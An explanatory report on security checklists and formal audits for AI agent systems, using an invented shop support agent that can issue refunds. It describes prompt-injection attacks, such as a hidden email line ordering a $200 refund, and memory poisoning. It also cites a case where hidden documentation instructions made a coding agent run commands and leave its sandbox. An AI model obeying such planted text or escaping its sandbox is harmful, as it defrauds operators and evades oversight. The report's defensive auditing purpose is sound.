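# Security checklists and formal security audits for AI agent systems

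## What are AI agent systems, security checklists and formal audits?

A security checklist is a fixed list of risks, questions or controls that a reviewer marks as met, unmet or not applicable. A formal security audit is a systematic, independent and documented examination of evidence against stated requirements, and it produces a report that outsiders can rely on. Companies have long used both on ordinary software and the organisations that run it, and now also use them on AI agent systems. In these systems, a language model (a program that generates text by predicting what comes next) reads incoming material, calls other software and takes actions on someone's behalf. "Formal" refers to the audit's procedure and the examiner's independence. A formal audit is different from formal verification, which is mathematical proof of a program's behaviour.

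### The parts of an AI agent system

An AI agent system consists of a language model together with the tools, permissions, memory, surrounding code and hosting through which it acts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the code that equips the model with tools "scaffolding software" in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The scaffolding typically runs a loop. It sends the model text containing the operator's instructions, the material to process and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a database lookup. If the model requests a tool, the scaffolding carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating until the model returns a final answer.

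This report uses one invented example throughout. An online shop runs a support agent that reads 10,000 customer emails a month, looks up orders, sends replies and can refund up to $200 without approval. The shop rents the model from an AI developer and accesses it over the internet, and its own engineers wrote the scaffolding. The tools are the order database, the outgoing mail server and the payment service. The permissions are the credentials that determine what the agent may do with each tool. The agent's memory holds notes on earlier conversations with the same customer.

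Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, list more of the components whose failures an AI system inherits, including the data that shaped the model's behaviour in training and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Many of these components are outside the shop's control, which affects what an examiner can see. They also treat agency as a matter of degree. A program that scores an application for a human decision-maker has little agency, and they think it needs only a conventional model audit. A procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without approval between steps has a great deal. The support agent is closer to the procurement agent because it pays out money in response to a stranger's email.

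### Prompt injection

NIST separates the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms, from those that come with the embedded model. The model risks it lists are hostile data that reaches the model in training or use, deliberately planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with, such as following the literal wording of a goal in a way that defeats its intent.

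The most immediate of these for the support agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose a customer's email asks where a parcel is and also contains, in white text on a white background, a line telling the assistant to refund $200 on the order. The attacker doesn't need a password, malicious code or access to the shop's servers.

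Security engineers often liken prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the user's input to the database separately from the command so that the database can't run it as code. A language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training the model to prefer the operator's instructions, or marking the email as data, makes a successful attack less likely, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He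 thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

He therefore advises limiting the damage. The worst case for an agent is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to its tools, so the most important safeguards are ordinary code outside the model. He endorses the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this rule would mean the support agent could never use the refund tool, because it always works from customers' emails. A shop that wants automatic refunds has to accept some risk and limit it in other ways.

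*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of attempts achieved the attacker's goal. This share, called the attack success rate, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Newer models do better, though unevenly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, which covers a later Gray Swan comparison, gives rates from 2.3% to 94.3% across models.

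The strongest evidence against David C's pessimism is that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That figure is Anthropic's own and covers only browser use. Failure rates can differ greatly between settings. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed straight into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content such as emails and web pages. The support agent faces hidden attacks. If 100 of its 10,000 monthly emails contained one and the 3.77% rate held for this task, which nobody has measured, about four would get through. A falling rate reduces the expected loss, but it does not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

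An assistant's memory can prolong an attack. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia describes how an attacker can plant a false fact or instruction once and have the assistant act on it weeks later, in a conversation the attacker isn't part of. So far, most demonstrations of the technique have come from researchers.

### What counts as a checklist and what counts as an audit

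Security checklists and audits are among the older practices that partly carry over to AI agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that fundamental security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

A checklist for the support agent might include questions about whether the system logs every tool call, whether a person approves refunds above a set amount, and whether anyone has tested the agent with hostile emails. One published list, from the software security non-profit OWASP, covers the top ten risks for language-model applications and ranks prompt injection first. Someone on the team that built the system usually fills in the checklist. If the shop sends its answers to a business customer without outside verification, the result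 is a self-assessment.

The standard definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), known by its number as ISO 19011, calls an audit a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. The terms around that definition are easiest to see in the example:

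- The audit criteria are the requirements that the auditor compares with the evidence. One might read: a person approves every refund above $200.
- Audit evidence is verifiable information that bears on the criteria, here the payment records and the approval log.
- A finding is the result of comparing the two. It indicates conformity or nonconformity.
- The conclusion is the overall result, once the auditor has considered all the findings and the purpose of the audit.
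- The scope sets the boundaries, including the period covered: say, the agent in live use from March to August, with one named version of the model.

ISO wrote the guidelines for auditing management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. ISO allows the guidelines to be used for other audits if the auditors have the specific competence needed. For an AI agent, that includes knowing how language models fail.

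ISO divides audits by who conducts them. In a first-party or internal audit, the organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the examiner has an interest in the organisation, as when a retail chain that sells through the shop sends its own staff. In a third-party audit, the examiner is either a public authority or an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body. An auditor does not always have to be an outsider to be independent in ISO's sense. Under an older ISO text, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces, auditors must at minimum not be responsible for what they audit. The shop's finance department could meet that minimum for the support agent, but the engineers who built the agent could not.

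In everyday usage, many tools and web pages apply the word "audit" more loosely, to any review that a team makes of its own product. The JavaScript package manager npm, for example, has an "audit" command that only compares a project's components with a list of known flaws. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that specialists use the phrase "auditing agentic AI" both for independent reviewers examining a company's agents and for auditors using their own agents to test a company's controls. In what follows, "formal audit" means an examination of an agent system by people from outside the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria and with a written conclusion. An in-house examination that meets ISO's conditions is called an internal audit, and any other in-house check is called a review.

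### Assessments that people mistake for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the umbrella term. An assessment may involve evaluation, which measures or characterises a system's properties, or verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, or both. An audit is one systematic, evidence-based kind of assessment. The table compares audits with related terms.

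| Assessment | Who does it | Against what | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security checklist | Usually the team that builds or runs the system | A fixed list of risks, questions or controls | A list of marked items |
| Vulnerability scan | Staff or contractors with an automated tool | A database of known flaws and unsafe settings | A list of possible flaws to look into |
| Penetration test | Security testers, in-house or external | An agreed target, under agreed rules | The weaknesses they exploited, with advice on repair |
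| Red-team exercise | People or software playing the attacker | An attacker's goal, such as an unauthorised refund | Successful attacks, sometimes with a success rate |
| Model evaluation | The model's developer, a laboratory or a public institute | A benchmark or set of test tasks | Scores for the model under test conditions |
| Formal audit | Auditors from outside the organisation | Stated criteria, within a stated scope | Findings and a conclusion in a report |
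| Certification | A certification body | A published standard | A certificate for a defined scope |
| Attestation report | An independent accountant | The company's description of its controls, and set criteria | A signed opinion |
| Formal verification | Engineers with proof software | A mathematical specification | A proof, or a case in which the property fails |

A vulnerability scan works well on the shop's web server but poorly on text meant for a model, because a scanner that looks for malicious code has nothing to match when an attack is written in English. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the vendor Ox Security reports on suspicious components that it flagged among "agent skills", packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. Of these components, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions inside a tool that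 the agent uses), and none contained code that runs on installation. Ox sells security products, so it has a stake in the finding.

Penetration tests and red-team exercises are forms of adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make a system fail. Penetration testers usually look for as many exploitable weaknesses as they can find in an agreed target, while a red team pursues a goal by any permitted route. Developers also run adversarial tests in-house. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models so that it could fix weaknesses before wider release. An auditor may use such results as evidence, but a list of successful attacks does not show whether the shop met any particular requirement. If no attack succeeds, the testers may simply have run out of time.

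A model's evaluation result may not hold for an agent built on that model. The 2.0% rate for Opus 5 comes from someone else's test environment, and the shop's agent has its own instructions, tools and filters, any of which could raise or lower the rate. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system from one component examined in isolation.

Certification and attestation are closer to auditing, because both rest on audit-like work. A third party issues a certificate after an audit shows that an organisation or product meets a standard. In an attestation report, of which SOC 2 is the best known in software, an accountant gives an opinion on the controls that a company describes. Formal verification is less closely related to auditing. Engineers could in principle prove that the payment code never releases more than $200 without a recorded approval, but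 they have no practical way to prove that a large language model will ignore every hostile email.

### What one can claim about a control

A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure. One of the support agent's controls is that the payment service requires a person to approve refunds above $200. One can make three claims about this control, each harder to support than the last.

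The weakest claim is that the control exists. A reviewer can confirm this in an afternoon by reading the payment service's settings or by trying to issue a refund of $201.

The next is that its design is suitable, meaning that it would achieve its purpose if it worked as intended. The shop's limit falls short because it applies to each refund, and nothing caps the number of refunds the agent may grant. An attacker who sends ten emails about ten orders could collect $2,000 without triggering an approval. The limit's location also matters. A line in the model's instructions that forbids refunds above $200 and a check in the payment code both exist, but hostile text can persuade the model to ignore the instruction, while it has no effect on the payment check.

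The strongest claim is that the control worked over a period, which auditors call operating effectiveness. To support it, an auditor might sample refunds above $200 from six months of payment records and look for a matching approval that predates each payment. This could reveal that an engineer had switched the check off for a busy weekend in May. Reading a sound design document or inspecting the settings in August would not reveal that.

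This claim is harder to sustain for agents because their parts change so often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds. A change can make the evidence for one control outdated without affecting the evidence for another. If the developer replaces the model in June, the approval check in the payment code works as before, so its records from March still count as evidence. But the March records of how well the agent resisted hostile emails describe a model that the shop no longer uses.

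An auditor also has to decide how much assurance to provide, meaning how much confidence the audit should give people who took no part in it. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that, for example, the controls worked throughout the period. Limited assurance requires less work, often mainly enquiries and analysis, and the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest the controls had failed.

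## What can a completed checklist establish?

The evidence behind the ticks on a completed checklist can vary greatly in strength, from six months of records to an engineer's memory. The wording of the items also matters, because some name a risk to think about and others state a requirement that a reviewer can test. For AI agents, OWASP publishes a list of risks, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and a set of testable requirements, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS).

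### Ten risks to think about

OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The table lists each risk with an example of how it could affect the online shop's support agent.

| Number | Risk | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | A hidden line in an email replaces the agent's task with the attacker's |
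| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its refund tool harmfully, within its permissions |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent works under a login that allows more than its job needs |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a model or tool that the shop obtains from outside |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Text from an email ends up running as a program on the shop's server |
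| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | An attacker plants a false note that the agent relies on weeks later |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message appears to come from the warehouse's agent |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads through others that act on its output |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A supervisor approves a bad refund because the agent's summary is persuasive |
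| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent drifts from its purpose and keeps acting |

OWASP's announcement (2025) highlighted the first three. In a goal hijack, an attacker changes what the agent is working towards. Prompt injection is one route, but LatticeFlow AI's test definition also includes deceptive tool outputs, forged messages from other agents and poisoned outside data. A hijack can do more damage than a single bad reply because the agent plans several steps from its goal. Once the support agent's task becomes "compensate the sender", it looks up an order, issues the refund and writes a courteous confirmation. Each step is part of its normal work, so none looks wrong in isolation.

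Tool misuse means the agent causes harm with a tool it has permission to use. An attacker can cause this, as with the ten emails that collect $200 each, but so can a technical fault. If the payment service pays a refund and then fails to confirm it, the agent may try again and pay twice. A check on whether the agent may call the refund tool would pass in both cases. Preventing misuse requires rules about how the agent uses the tool, such as a daily cap or a limit of one refund per order.

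Identity and privilege abuse concerns whose authority the agent acts under. Suppose the shop gave the agent the support manager's login. The agent could then change prices and read staff records, and the logs would attribute its actions to the manager. Giving the agent its own account corrects the logs but doesn't necessarily limit its access. If that account can read every order, a customer who asks about a stranger's order may get an answer, because the database checks only the agent's rights, not the customer's. The shop can prevent this by passing the customer's identity with each lookup, so that the database returns only that customer's orders.

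OWASP accurately describes the list as a "clear starting point". The list has no pass threshold, so a tick beside ASI01 means only that someone has considered goal hijacks.

### What OWASP changed in 2026

OWASP (2026) dates the new edition of its older list, the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, to August 3. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing vendor Invicti, the LLM list now covers a model that serves as a component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts. The shop needs both lists because its agent drafts text and spends money.

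Prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information kept the first two places. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Supply chain risks and data poisoning each dropped one place, to fourth and fifth. Unbounded consumption (attackers running up the operator's computing costs) and misinformation are next. Hidden context exposure, in eighth place, expands the old entry on leaked instructions to include tool descriptions and policy text. The last two entries are weaknesses in the databases that models search and careless handling of model output.

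The ranking method matters to any team that works down the list from the top. OWASP had previously relied on a vote of practitioners. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had used the incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to heavy investment in defences, which leaves fewer successful attacks to record. That may be right, but injections would also be missing from the databases if victims failed to notice them or had no reason to report them. A shop that loses $2,000 in refunds, for example, is unlikely to file a vulnerability report. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents, and finished seventh overall.

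The other change concerns enforcement. On September 2, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard (ACS) as a donation. ACS is a specification for software that its developers released as an open-source project in May, according to Business Wire. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project with the same initials.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes how agent platforms can provide hooks, points where outside code can inspect an action and intervene. When the shop's agent requested a refund, the platform would pause the request at a hook, and a policy written by the shop would compare the amount with the shop's limits. The platform would then pay or refuse. This turns a checklist item into a rule that applies to every refund, but the shop may still have chosen the wrong rule, such as one that limits each refund but not the daily total.

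### Requirements that a reviewer can test

AISVS is closer to a set of audit criteria. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which range from training data and input validation to monitoring. Two chapters deal directly with agents. One covers orchestration, which is how agents use tools and work together to carry out tasks, and the other covers the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect models to tools.

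Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. OWASP describes Level 1 as the baseline for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for customer-facing systems and those that process personal data, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure, where defenders expect sophisticated attacks. The support agent answers customers and handles their addresses, so the shop should aim for Level 2.

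OWASP wants every AISVS requirement to be something a person can check. According to a draft preface to the standard, each requirement begins with "Verify that", and OWASP leaves out subjective or aspirational guidance. AISVS also leaves out general application security, which an older OWASP standard covers, so a company could meet all 191 requirements and still have a website vulnerable to SQL injection.

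Readers of a completed AISVS checklist need to know which version the reviewer used. In version 1.0, requirement C9.4.3 concerns credential rotation. In OWASP's draft *AI Security Controls Inventory*, from March 2026, 9.4.3 concerns audit logs that reveal tampering, and credential rotation is 9.4.4. If a supplier worked from the draft and wrote "9.4.3: met", a reader using version 1.0 would think the answer was about credential rotation. OWASP recommends the form "v1.0-C9.4.3" for this reason.

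### What a tick proves

Requirement C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Identity credentials are the keys the agent uses to prove to other software that it is the shop's agent. Replacing them regularly limits how long a stolen key remains useful. A reviewer can settle whether the requirement is met by reading the schedule in the system that stores the keys, comparing it with the creation dates of the last few keys, and trying an old key to confirm that the payment service rejects it. Two competent reviewers with the same access should reach the same answer.

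Even this answer establishes little, because rotating keys once every five years would meet the requirement for a defined schedule. The requirement also does not limit what a key permits, so a newly rotated key may still give the agent far too much access.

Resistance to prompt injection is much harder to establish. The draft inventory lists the relevant control, number 2.1.1, as "Prompt injection detection ruleset / service". *The first real standard for AI security*, an unsigned blog post from April 2026, paraphrases the underlying requirement as treating all external inputs as untrusted and screening them. A reviewer can establish that the control exists by confirming that the shop has such a filter and that every email passes through it. But the reviewer cannot learn from the settings how many hostile emails get past the filter and then succeed against the model, which is what the shop's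 customers would like to know.

Testing provides better evidence, but it only measures a rate for particular attacks against a particular version. The draft inventory lists testing only known attack patterns, without adaptive attacks, as a common pitfall. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and adjusts. A tick on a checklist reduces the test result to "yes" and leaves out the number of attempts, their quality and the date.

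The following table lists eight items for the support agent, with invented answers. The first item is C9.4.3, and the others adapt controls from the draft inventory.

| Item | Answer and its basis | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule | Yes. The schedule is 90 days, the dates of the last three keys match it, and the payment service rejects the old keys | Rotation worked over the last three cycles |
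| 2. The agent has its own identity and does not borrow an employee's | Yes. The payment service and the database each list a separate account for the agent | On the day of the check, both services could distinguish the agent from staff |
| 3. A person approves refunds above $200, and each approval covers one exact refund | Yes. In a test copy, a reviewer could not issue $201 unapproved or change an amount after approval | The check exists and blocked both attempts in the test copy |
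| 4. A hard limit caps the agent's total spending | No. Nothing limits the number of refunds per day | The design has a gap that an attacker could exploit with small refunds |
| 5. A filter screens incoming text for prompt injection | Yes. August's log has a filter result for each of the 10,000 emails | The filter ran on every email in August |
| 6. The team has tested the agent with hostile emails | Yes. In June, none of 50 emails from a public collection produced a refund | The June version withstood those 50 emails |
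| 7. The logs allow a reviewer to reconstruct each action | Yes. A reviewer traced three refunds from email to payment | The logs were sufficient for those three refunds |
| 8. The team can shut the agent down and revoke its credentials at once | Yes. The team leader remembers setting this up | The team leader believes that it is possible |

A score of seven out of eight would give a recollection the same weight as three cycles of records. The one "no" may be the most useful answer, since a team has little reason to invent a gap in its own system, and it identifies what the engineers should build next. Item 6 is weaker than it looks, because if one in 50 such emails succeeded on average, a batch of 50 would still produce no successes more than a third of the time. Six months of live payment records would make item 3 much stronger.

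### What checklists do well

Item 4 shows the main benefit. Engineers who build an approval step for large refunds can easily forget to cap the total, and a question about spending caps takes a minute to ask. If someone asks it while the team is still designing the agent, the fix may take a few lines of code. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) reports that development teams find gaps earlier, and so redesign less, when they receive AISVS questions before or during construction. Blueinfy is a consultancy describing its own client work, and it gives no figures. The claim is still plausible because some questions, such as whether one customer's data can reach another customer's conversation, concern the architecture and take more work to address late.

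A published list also gives people the same words for the same problems. The shop's engineers, its payment provider and an outside tester can all refer to ASI03 and mean roughly the same thing. When OWASP released the agentic list, Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity called it a "shared language of the major risks". For each requirement, the AISVS research wiki also describes the attacks that the control counters, the evidence to collect and the known shortcomings of current tools. A reviewer new to AI can use it to learn what a good answer looks like.

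Checklists can also be repeated often, which matters for a system that changes every few weeks. AISVS is free to use, and OWASP suggests building its requirements into the automated tests that run whenever engineers change the code. Before each release, the shop could have software attempt an unapproved refund of $201 and stop the release if the payment goes through. An outside auditor who visits once a year cannot check that often. Some items are hard to automate, however. A script can confirm that the filter is on, but someone still has to think up new hostile emails.

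### Where checklists fall short

A reviewer who works only from a list will miss risks that are not on it. AISVS deliberately omits general application security. Coverage also changes between versions. The March 2026 draft had privacy requirements on matters such as consent and deletion, but 1.0 has no chapter devoted to privacy. Other risks are specific to one business. For example, a customer might email a shop's AI agent and falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. This is ordinary fraud. The email contains no hidden instruction, and the agent does what the shop designed it to do. A general security checklist is unlikely to specify how much evidence of a lost parcel the agent should demand.

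Failures that arise from combinations of functions are harder to anticipate. The support agent has to read emails from strangers, look up orders and send replies. A reviewer could reasonably approve each function on its own. Together, they let an attacker send an email that makes the agent look up another customer's address and send it back to the attacker.

Controls can also fail in combination. *The first real standard for AI security* describes a March 2026 case involving a coding agent from the data company Snowflake. PromptArmor, a security firm, found that instructions hidden in a project's documentation could make the agent run an attacker's command. The product had a human approval step, but the code that decided which commands needed approval did not inspect commands nested inside others. It also had a sandbox (an isolated area meant to contain damage), but the agent could set an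 option to run outside it. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw. A reviewer who asked only whether the product had an approval step and a sandbox could have ticked both boxes. AISVS partly addresses this problem because its draft inventory includes tests of an agent's whole workflow together with its tools, though the value of those tests depends on which combinations the testers try.

Another problem is that vague wording lets teams tick the same item for very different safeguards. One of LatticeFlow AI's controls for goal hijacking is to treat all natural-language inputs as untrusted. A team could claim to meet it with anything from a line in the model's instructions to a separate model that has no access to tools. Requirements that sound precise can also leave room for interpretation. The draft inventory calls for approval of "high-impact" actions, such as deployment, deletion, financial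 actions and notifications. On a strict reading, a person would have to approve every refund the support agent makes, and perhaps every email it sends. If the shop defines "high-impact" as above $200, it can tick the same item without changing its system. A reader who sees only the tick cannot tell which definition the shop chose.

The last problem is that the answers may be unverified. The person who ticks the items has often built the system and may want to release it soon. If a business customer has asked for the answers, the shop could lose a contract by answering "no". Suppliers have the same incentive when they complete questionnaires about themselves, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's AI-CAIQ. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Mark Beard warns that governance documents alone do not prove that controls work, and he advises against treating AISVS as an annual checklist. Beard works for LRQA,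 which sells assurance services, but the eight answers above support his point. For example, the answer to item 8 would be the same whether or not the team had tested the shutdown that morning.

OWASP does not certify anyone against AISVS. The standard's documentation describes no certification scheme, and OWASP's general policy rules one out. OWASP's *Assessment and Certification*, guidance for a related standard on software components, states that the organisation "does not certify any vendors, verifiers or software". According to an archived OWASP page, any vendor claiming an "OWASP certification" is mistaken. Other companies may assess a system against an OWASP standard and issue their own report. A supplier's claim that an agent is "AISVS certified" is therefore backed only by the company that assessed it or by the supplier itself.

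### Do checklists change outcomes?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of security breaches at organisations with and without a checklist for AI agents. The best evidence on whether checklists improve results comes from surgery, where researchers can count deaths and complications.

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The operating team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checking that the patient has received antibiotics in time, and counting instruments and sponges.

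*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied the introduction of a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, some rich and some poor. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff completed all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked for 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%.

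The study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals during the same months could explain part of the fall in deaths. Staff also knew that researchers were observing them, which may have made them more careful. The death rate fell most in the poorer hospitals, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the richer ones it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied a much larger rollout in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist in July 2010. The study used administrative health records from 101 hospitals to compare 109,341 procedures in the three months before adoption with 106,370 in the three months after. The death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication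 rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

The checklist may have reduced deaths in Ontario even though the fall was not statistically significant. The estimated odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth or no reduction, but they are hard to reconcile with a benefit as large as the one in the eight-hospital study, where the death rate fell by almost half.

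Researchers have offered several explanations for the difference. Ontario's patients had a lower risk of death to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The earlier study may have overstated the benefit because of its design. The explanation most relevant to security is about how people used the checklist. In the eight hospitals, local leaders and researchers introduced it with lectures, written materials and direct guidance. Ontario's hospitals adopted it under a reporting requirement, with varying amounts of training, and reported using it in nearly all operations. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the most likely reason for the result was that many teams had not actually used the checklist. If he is right, the hospitals' compliance figures measured how reliably staff completed the form. The Ontario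 study could not test this directly because it had no observers in the operating rooms.

Surgical checklists are an imperfect guide to security checklists. A surgical team uses its checklist with the patient present and can correct an omission immediately, whereas a security reviewer may complete a form weeks before an attack. Surgeons also do not face an opponent who can read the published checklist and look for what it leaves out. The comparison holds better for how people use the checklist. Engineers who discuss each item before a release, and postpone the release when they find a missing spending cap, are using their checklist much as the trained surgical teams did. A supplier that fills in the same items because a customer's purchasing department requires them is more like the Ontario hospitals, and its completed form is weaker evidence that anything changed.

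## What does a formal audit do that a checklist does not?

A formal audit can start from the same requirements as a checklist, but auditors look for evidence that supports or contradicts each answer, and they record enough for another examiner to follow their reasoning. The shop's own review of refund approvals ends when it ticks "yes", and the auditor then tests that answer.

### From scope to retest

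Firms divide the work in different ways, but an audit of the support agent would normally include these steps.

| Step | In the shop's case | Document it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on scope and criteria | The shop and the auditor agree to examine the live agent from March to August against a list of requirements | Signed terms and an audit plan |
| Independence check | The auditor confirms that nobody on the audit team built the agent or gains from a good result | Independence declaration |
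| Threat model | The auditor maps where strangers' text enters the system and what it could lead to | Data-flow diagram and list of attack paths |
| Evidence gathering | The auditor interviews staff and collects settings, code and payment records | Working papers |
| Testing | The auditor sends hostile emails and attempts forbidden refunds in a test copy | Test log with inputs, versions and results |
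| Findings | The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria and rates each problem | Findings register with severity ratings |
| Auditee's response | The shop, as the organisation under audit, corrects factual mistakes and says what it will fix | Written response and action plan |
| Report | The auditor states a conclusion and the reasons for it | Signed report, sometimes with a public summary |
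| Retest | The auditor repeats the failed tests after the shop has made its repairs | Retest record |

The two sides agree on the criteria before anyone collects evidence, so that neither can change the standard once results come in. The shop would also describe its system and controls in writing. US defence contractors must write such a description, called a system security plan. The plan covers the system's boundaries, its connections to other systems and how the company meets each requirement, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule behind a scheme for checking contractors' security. An auditor treats such a description as a set of claims to test.

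A threat model describes what attackers want, where they can get in and what they could reach from there. For the support agent, it would cover the path of an incoming email through the filter, the model and the memory to the refund tool. An auditor with ten days for testing uses the threat model to decide what to test in that time, and a general checklist can't serve that purpose.

Auditors usually rate a finding's severity by how much harm the weakness could cause and how easily an attacker could exploit it. On a checklist, the shop's missing cap on total refunds would count as one "no", and so would a key that engineers replaced after 100 days instead of 90. An auditor would rate the missing cap high, since anyone who can send email could try to profit from it, and the late key replacement low.

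In a formal audit, the auditee sees the findings before the report is final, because auditors also make mistakes. The Department of Defense (2021) lets contractors rebut their assessed scores and settles any dispute before posting the scores. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to have a similar chance to correct factual errors, with safeguards against pressure on the auditor's conclusions.

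The audit report shows outsiders what the auditor did and what the evidence can support. An example from outside AI is *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO report gives the dates of the work and the auditing standards GAO followed, and states that they require "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for the findings. It also records that the Defense Department agreed with GAO's recommendation.

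A retest shows whether the repairs worked. Under the CMMC rule, a contractor that meets at least 80% of the requirements can receive a conditional status if the rule lets it postpone the rest. It then has 180 days to meet those requirements and pass a second assessment, or the status expires.

### Four ways to check the refund limit

Auditors gather evidence by inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance. These methods differ in strength. Suppose, for example, that a shop has answered "yes" to the requirement "A person approves every refund worth more than $200." Since March, the shop has also sold to British customers, who pay in pounds.

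Inquiry means asking people. The auditor asks the team leader, who says that the payment service holds any refund above $200 until a supervisor approves it. She is honestly describing what she set up, but the tick on the checklist was based on the same belief, so her answer adds no new evidence that the hold works. Inquiry is still useful for learning how a control is meant to work and where its records are.

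Observation means watching the control in use. For example, the auditor sits with a supervisor when a $240 refund arrives in the approval queue. The payment goes out only after the supervisor has read the email, checked the order and approved the refund. The auditor no longer depends on anyone's description of the control, but has seen only one refund, handled by someone who knew an auditor was watching.

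Inspection means examining documents, settings and records. The auditor opens the payment service's settings and finds a limit of 200. An engineer supplies a list of refunds above $200 from March to August. The auditor picks 25 and finds that each has an approval dated before the payment. This evidence covers six months and doesn't rely on anyone's memory. Its weakness is the list, which the engineer made by searching for refunds with an amount greater than 200.

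In re-performance, the auditor independently carries out the control again. The auditor gets records of every refund directly from the shop's payment processor, converts each amount to dollars and looks for an approval for each refund above $200. Eleven refunds in pounds have none. The payment code compares the amount with 200 and ignores the currency, so a £190 refund passes even though it is worth $247 at $1.30 to the pound. In the test copy, the auditor requests a £190 refund and the payment service releases it without approval.

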